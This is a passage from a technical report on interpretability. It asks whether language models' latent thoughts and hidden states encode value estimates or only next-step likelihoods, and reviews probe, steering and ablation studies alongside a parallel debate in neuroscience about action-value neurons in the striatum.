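| 3 written | 4.2 | 48.3% | 42.7% |
| 5 latent | 15.8 | 69.1% | 39.4% |
| 5 written | 1.4 | 44.1% | 43.6% |

Latent thoughts kept more possibilities open, as Hao and colleagues had suggested. But the number of different answers fell with each latent step. Cui and colleagues reasoned that a true breadth-first search would accumulate different answers, so they concluded that the model drops some paths before exploring them properly.

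The fall alone is consistent with a value function, because the search Hao and colleagues proposed drops poor branches and so should also end up with fewer candidates. The accuracy figures are harder to reconcile with their proposal. If the model kept the promising branches and dropped the others, the most common answer should be right more often as reasoning continued. Instead, it was right less often, and the chance that at least one of the 100 samples was correct fell by 13 points.

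#### Steering the thoughts

Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, give a more favourable account of latent thoughts. They could recover much of the hidden state of a written reasoning step from the corresponding thoughts with a simple linear map, and they could steer answers by editing the thoughts.

| Change to the thoughts | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
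| Remove all of them | 10.7% |
| Turn one towards the correct answer | 21.5% |
| Adjust one to make the correct answer more likely | 24.1% |
| Replace all with thoughts from another problem | 2.5% |

Chang and colleagues take this as evidence that the thoughts are a compressed form of reasoning that controls the outcome. The edits show that the model responds to its thoughts, but the most effective ones used the correct answer to decide how to change the vector, so they may have added information that the thought didn't contain. The transplants are closer to a test of what the thoughts normally contribute, and they changed few answers, while transplanting written reasoning changed 95.0%.

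Dilgren and Wiegreffe's work on arithmetic supports part of the favourable account. In 93% of the cases where GPT-2 Coconut answered correctly, they could find a complete valid solution among the words its thoughts most resembled, if they also allowed numbers from the question. Solutions to unrelated problems turned up at most 8% of the time. But they found intermediate results such as 30, 40 and 70, which indicate what the model is calculating, not how likely it is to succeed.

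### Accurate without being used

For fine-tuned Coconut on ProsQA, these experiments contradict the claim that implicit values in the latent thoughts guide the model to its answer. The equality between next-step likelihood and expected optimal value is unaffected, because under its premises it holds whether or not the model uses the number.

In a normal run, Coconut goes through all six thoughts and then answers, without ever choosing a step from the probabilities that Hao and colleagues measured. They measured those probabilities in a separate run, in which they interrupted the model and made it write. The probabilities determine what the model writes only in that interrupted run.

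Suppose a model answers 98% of puzzles correctly by working directly from the question. When interrupted after one thought, it gives the most likely next step a probability of 0.7, and that step is correct in 70% of such cases. If the other premises hold, 0.7 equals the step's expected optimal value, given what the model has computed for that prediction. This probability would be just as accurate in Aswal and colleagues' control model, which has no fed-back thoughts to guide a search.

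Aswal and colleagues measured the average probability that a model gives to nodes that can reach the target. That average can't establish whether real readouts are calibrated. An average of 0.7 could come from a model that is right about 70% of the steps it rates at 0.7, or from one that is certain every time and wrong in three puzzles out of ten.

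## How to tell a value estimate from a next-step prediction

The claim that a model estimates value differs from the claim that it predicts next steps only if the model contains a score that tracks the chance of success even where the next-step likelihood doesn't. The likelihoods generally can't be that score because they add up to 1 in every state, but some other number in the model's hidden states might be. Hao and colleagues make the stronger claim that such a score also guides what the model does, which needs separate evidence.

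### Five tests

In each situation below, a pure next-step predictor and a value estimator would behave differently.

| Situation | Next-step predictor | Value estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Two correct steps, equally common in the training data | Scores each about 0.5 | Scores each near 1 |
| A dead end | Spreads a total of 1 over the next steps, as usual | Gives the whole state a score near 0 |
| A common step that often fails and a rare one that works | Scores the common step higher | Scores the rare step higher |
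| The payoff changes but the step frequencies don't | Keeps the same scores | Changes its scores to match |
| Someone raises the supposed value of one step | Chooses as before | Chooses that step more often |

The test with two correct steps works only if the model identifies both as correct. A value estimator that gave each step an equal chance of being the only correct one would also score each at 0.5. A tester can reduce this risk by using puzzles whose single-path versions the model solves reliably.

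A score may fall at a dead end only because the state is unfamiliar. Demonstrations that always succeed never pass through dead ends, but they also leave out some winning positions, such as the detour through gerpus in Tom's puzzle. A value estimator should score the detour high and the dead end low, whereas a measure of familiarity would score both low.

To compare a common poor step with a rare good one, the tester needs a demonstrator with bad habits and has to specify who takes the later steps. If the model would make mistakes after the better step, a low score for that step could be an accurate estimate of the model's own chances of success.

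Changing the payoff is an old method in animal learning. Experimenters train a rat to press a lever for food, then make the food undesirable while the rat has no access to the lever. According to the review *Predictive representations* (2024), rats tend to press less after moderate training, as they would if they were acting to get the food, but tend to keep pressing out of habit after extensive training.

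A researcher could train a language model on solutions that each end in a grade, then add separate statements that a certain answer now earns a lower grade. These statements include no new solutions, so the frequency of each step stays the same. A value estimator should lower its scores for steps that lead to that answer, but nothing in the added data would lead a pure next-step predictor to do so.

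Failing this test wouldn't rule out a value estimate, because a learner that stores values from past rewards doesn't update them until it receives new rewards. Passing wouldn't prove that the model looks ahead, because it could also pass by storing how often each state leads to each later state and combining those frequencies with the new payoffs.

Editing the supposed value signal tests whether the model uses it. But a vector that directly favours the word for a step will make the model write that step, even if the vector has nothing to do with value. The tester should look for effects that favouring a word wouldn't have, such as the model abandoning its current approach when the tester lowers the score for its position.

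### What a probe can and can't show

Most of the evidence comes from *probes*, small models trained to predict something from a network's hidden states. Researchers often evaluate probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

A language model computes its next-step likelihoods from its hidden states, so a probe on those states can use any information about success that the likelihoods contain. Suppose a calibrated model faces puzzles with one correct step each, and gives its top step a likelihood of 0.9 in half of them and 0.5 in the other half. A probe that recovers only this likelihood will predict whether the top step is correct with an AUROC of 0.74, so that score is not evidence of a separate success signal.

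*Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) found the same overlap for grammar. A simple regression recovered much of a sentence's log-probability from the hidden states, and adding that log-probability as an input to a grammaticality probe gave no consistent improvement. We would expect this if the hidden states already contained the information, so adding likelihood to a probe is a poor control. A better control starts with a predictor given only the likelihoods and measures how much adding the hidden states improves it. Another compares steps that have equal likelihoods but different chances of success.

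Probes can also rely on how difficult the question is. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.881 for predicting, before the model writes any code, whether its program will pass its tests. Prompt length alone gave 0.657, so the researchers subtracted the part of each hidden-state coordinate that length could predict linearly. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), hidden states improved the prediction of correct answers by only 2.4 percentage points over the best prompt-based baseline, which was within the noise.

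A probe can also use a state's position in the solution as a shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) controls for this by shuffling the outcomes among states at the same position and training a second probe on the shuffled labels. The second probe can learn only how often states at each position lead to success, so the real probe has to beat it to show that it uses more than position.

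A probe can also be compared with several measures of the model's output. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) uses three: the average uncertainty of the next-token probabilities, the agreement among repeated answers, and the probability that the model says "Yes" when asked if a statement is correct.

### Success signals in hidden states

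*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tests a correctness probe 48 tokens into the reasoning, on answers that hadn't yet stated a result. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.758, against 0.515 for surface features of the text. When comparing answers across questions, it did no better than a language model fine-tuned to read the visible text, although some signal remained when comparing two answers to the same question.

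Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, trained a probe to predict a model's chance of success and found that fewer than 1% of the coordinates in a hidden state, which they call value neurons, were enough. Before the model had written anything, the probe's average AUROC over four models and two benchmarks was 0.67, compared with 0.62 for question length and 0.48 for the log-probability of the next token. The log-probability baseline covers one token rather than the steps of a solution, and Xu and colleagues didn't test the neurons with likelihood held fixed.

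They also trained a probe to predict the *temporal-difference error*, the change in the estimated chance of success from one paragraph to the next. If steps have deterministic results and there is no discounting, this is the advantage of the paragraph just written. For each paragraph, the model wrote four candidates and a scoring method chose one. The table gives the average accuracy of three models on a mathematics benchmark.

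| How the next paragraph was chosen | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Probe for temporal-difference error | 72.3% |
| Model's own estimate that the candidate is correct | 67.3% |
| Lowest token log-probability in the candidate | 66.2% |
| At random | 66.1% |
| Average token log-probability | 64.2% |
| Log-ratio of the trained model to its starting model | 63.5% |

Here a value-like score and likelihood were each used to make the same choices, and choosing by likelihood was no better than choosing at random. But the probe was trained on measured success rates from the same benchmark, while the log-probability methods had no such training, so some of the probe's advantage may come from those labels.

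*Latent Thinking Optimization* (2025) trains a classifier to predict from a model's latent thoughts whether its answer will be correct, then uses the classifier as a reward model to select better reasoning. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) shows that the type of probe affects how well it predicts success. When GPT-OSS-20B reasoned at length, a linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.64, and a small neural network reached 0.76.

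*Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) uses a linear probe in place of the separate value model that some reinforcement learning methods need. The probe was often more accurate than a value model the size of the language model. Choi and colleagues didn't control for likelihood, because they gave the probe token entropies, which summarize the next-token probabilities, as inputs. The probe's target was the average success rate of other attempts at the same question, so it estimates the value of the opening state and isn't trained to distinguish a good step from a bad one.

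Robot policies trained by imitation are another case, because their training includes no explicit success signal. In *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success*, Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the hidden states of such policies. They compared pairs of moments from the same task and time step, so the probes couldn't rely on the task or the elapsed time. The probe for one policy, Pi0.5, ranked about 92% of the pairs correctly, while shuffled labels gave chance results.

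But a probe can predict a lot about success from the scene itself. In the main test, the best probe on Pi0.5 explained 74% of the variance in outcomes. A probe on CLIP, a general image encoder that has never controlled a robot, explained 67%, and one on random projections explained 56%. The researchers also didn't test the likelihood of the robot's actions as a baseline. When they used the probe to help choose actions, success on one task rose from 26.7% to 44.3%, but they first ran each option in a simulator, which flagged any that succeeded.

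### When the likely step is the worse one

*Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) examined states where a language-model agent preferred the worse action. In one task, the agent crossed a small grid, seeing only neighbouring cells. A linear probe learned to predict the remaining distance to the goal after each move. In the other task, the agent shopped on a simulated website, and the value of a click was the average reward over 40 sampled continuations.

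| Task | Agent wrong, probe right | Agent right, probe wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | 34.2% to 58.3% of states | 0.1% to 1.8% |
| Shop | 39.8% to 43.9% | 8.3% to 12.7% |

The ranges cover three models. A probe that copied the agent's preferences would have been wrong whenever the agent was, so these hidden states contain information about value that the agent's top choice doesn't reflect. This is strong evidence, even though Luo and colleagues used simple heuristics rather than likelihood as baselines. It is less certain how much of the evaluation the model does itself. The agent's map was also readable from its hidden states, so a probe trained on distances could have learned to estimate them by combining the goal's location with nearby obstacles.

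In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked for a general representation of being on the right track in Qwen3-8B. They used conversations in which a writer tries to satisfy a hidden criterion, such as including a dash. They defined the value axis as the average hidden state after the text that met the criterion minus the average before it. On competition mathematics, the score along this axis dropped around the points where the model backtracked in its reasoning, as an estimate of the current state's value should.

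The score was also higher for correct programs than for corrupted copies. But one of the largest gaps, 0.69 standard deviations, came from replacing variable names with single letters, which normally leaves a program working. Real bugs and syntax errors were harder to separate from correct code. Renaming variables makes a program look less typical without making it less likely to succeed, so here the score behaved more like a likelihood than a value. Measuring the likelihood of each version would help determine which of the two the score tracks.

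### Changing the signal

Xu and colleagues set 1% of the coordinates in a single layer to zero. Removing the value neurons lowered accuracy on mathematics from 75.2% to an average of 20.3% across four layers. Accuracy was 74.6% when they removed random coordinates and 76.4% when they removed those most useful to a next-token probe. Recall of facts hardly changed.

Removing the value neurons hurt reasoning more than the loss of a value estimate would suggest. A model without a value estimate could still choose likely steps, yet accuracy fell to 1.2% when the neurons were removed from one layer. Xu and colleagues warn that these neurons may overlap with coordinates that have unusually large activations, in which case removing them could disrupt the model more generally.

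Steering had more specific effects. When Jiang and colleagues pushed Qwen's hidden states up the value axis, the model expressed more confidence and backtracked less. Pushing them down had the opposite effects. But raising the score of one option in a list didn't make the model choose it more often. Steering along a different axis, built by contrasting whole paragraphs before and after the first positive feedback, did raise the rate at which the model chose the option, from 37.7% to 44.1%. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the value axis tracks the model's confidence in its own progress, not how desirable an option is. In this report's terms, it resembles a state value more than an action value.

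Luo and colleagues also found that moving hidden states in the direction their probe used had little effect on the agent's choices. Edits based on how hidden states naturally change with value worked better, especially in later layers. They then built a controller that identified the better action with the probe and used these edits to push the agent towards it. Without the controller, the agents often didn't use the information the probe could read from their hidden states. With it, success on the grid rose from 14% to 30% for the smallest model, and the largest model's shopping reward rose from 0.358 to 0.452.

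A model can represent information without using it, even when the information is about its own next-word probabilities. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) identifies a representation of how uncertain a model is about its next word. Steering this representation across a range of 0.93 nats (a unit of entropy) changed the model's actual uncertainty by only 0.04 to 0.06 nats.

### The same confusion in neuroscience

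Neuroscientists have faced this problem with the striatum, a brain region involved in learning from reward. In a typical experiment, an animal repeatedly chooses between two options whose chances of reward change over time. The researchers fit a learning model to the animal's choices, use it to estimate the values of the two actions, Q₁ and Q₂, and look for neurons whose firing follows only one of them. Many studies reported such neurons.

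In *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered* (2018), Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein argued that this method can't separate action values from choice probabilities. They simulated a learner that adjusts its probability of choosing each option directly, without calculating any values, and gave it neurons that encode only that probability. The method classified 38% of these neurons as encoding action value. Adding the learner's actual choice to the analysis, a common safeguard, only lowered this to 36%.

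The error arises because the probability of choosing option 1 depends on Q₁ − Q₂, so it correlates with both values. Because firing is noisy, often only one of the two correlations is statistically significant. The neuron then looks as if it encodes a single value.

A separate problem is that action values change gradually as an animal learns, and many neurons' firing rates also drift slowly, so the two can appear related by chance. In recordings from the motor cortex of a monkey doing an unrelated task, the standard method labeled 36% of neurons as "action-value neurons".

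To remove the effect of drift, Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein compared each neuron's activity with the action values from its own session and from other sessions. In earlier recordings from rats, the standard method had classified 32% of neurons as encoding action value, but only 3.6% passed this test. Choice probability needed a separate control.

For that, they proposed using the sum of the two values. The covariance of Q₁ + Q₂ with Q₁ − Q₂ is Var(Q₁) − Var(Q₂), which is zero if the experimenter gives the two options equally variable rewards. A neuron that encodes choice probability should then correlate with the difference but not the sum, while an action-value neuron should correlate with both. The experimenter also has to mix the reward conditions randomly from trial to trial, so that drift can't produce either pattern, and analyse only data collected after learning has settled. These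 are the shares of simulated neurons that each method classified as encoding action value.

| What the neuron encodes | Standard method | Sum and difference |
|---|---|---|
| Action value | 42% | 32% |
| Choice probability | 38% | 5% |
| Nothing, but its firing drifts | 42% | 0.2% |

Softmax also discards the sum of the scores in a language model, so two good steps and two bad ones can get the same probabilities. Testing a model on a case with two correct steps, and then on one with none, applies the same control.

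Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021) replied in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values* by reanalyzing their own recordings from rats and monkeys. They used four tests designed to allow for drift, including the comparison across sessions. Action-value signals remained in several parts of the rat brain, including the striatum. The researchers also argued that the comparison across sessions can be too strict, because sessions with similar reward schedules produce similar action values.

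Their results on choice probability were mixed. Depending on the brain area, 25.8% to 62.5% of the neurons that responded to an action value also tracked the sum of the action values, which a neuron encoding only choice probability wouldn't do. But most areas carried a mix of action values, sums and differences, and few neurons encoded an action value alone. A later paper, *VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations*, reports that stimulating dopamine neurons in mice was enough to create action-value signals in some striatal neurons.

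Researchers also use the correlational method on language models. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (2024) looks for features that correlate with the temporal-difference errors of reinforcement learning agents on three tasks. Quantities that change gradually over a task, or that depend on the model's choice probabilities, could also produce such correlations.

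### If two descriptions always agree

Even if likelihood and value always agree, we can still ask which one the model computes. One could object that they are then a single fact with two names. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein answered a similar objection, that choice probabilities implicitly encode action values because the two are correlated. They replied that a claim about action values is a claim about how decisions are made, because it implies that the brain calculates values and uses them to choose. Their simulated learner made good choices without doing so.

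The objection is right about the numbers for puzzles that meet the premises of the single-path argument. But a model trained only on such puzzles can also be given other kinds, and on those a next-step predictor and a value estimator would behave differently, even if they had the same training loss. Suppose a search program uses the model's scores and drops every step that scores below 0.2. Given a puzzle with ten correct first steps, a next-step predictor might score each of them 0.1, so the program would drop them all and fail to solve an easy puzzle. With a value estimator, it would keep all ten. In a dead-end branch with one arrow leading onward, a predictor that had learned to follow arrows would keep the program going, while a value estimator would make it turn back.

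Training on single-path puzzles doesn't determine what a model does with other puzzles, so the question needs experiments. On new puzzles, a model might also behave like neither a predictor nor a value estimator. The objection would succeed if no puzzle, change of payoff or edit to the hidden states could ever separate the two descriptions. But Bachmann and Nagarajan's path-star models followed wrong arms to the end, which already separates them.
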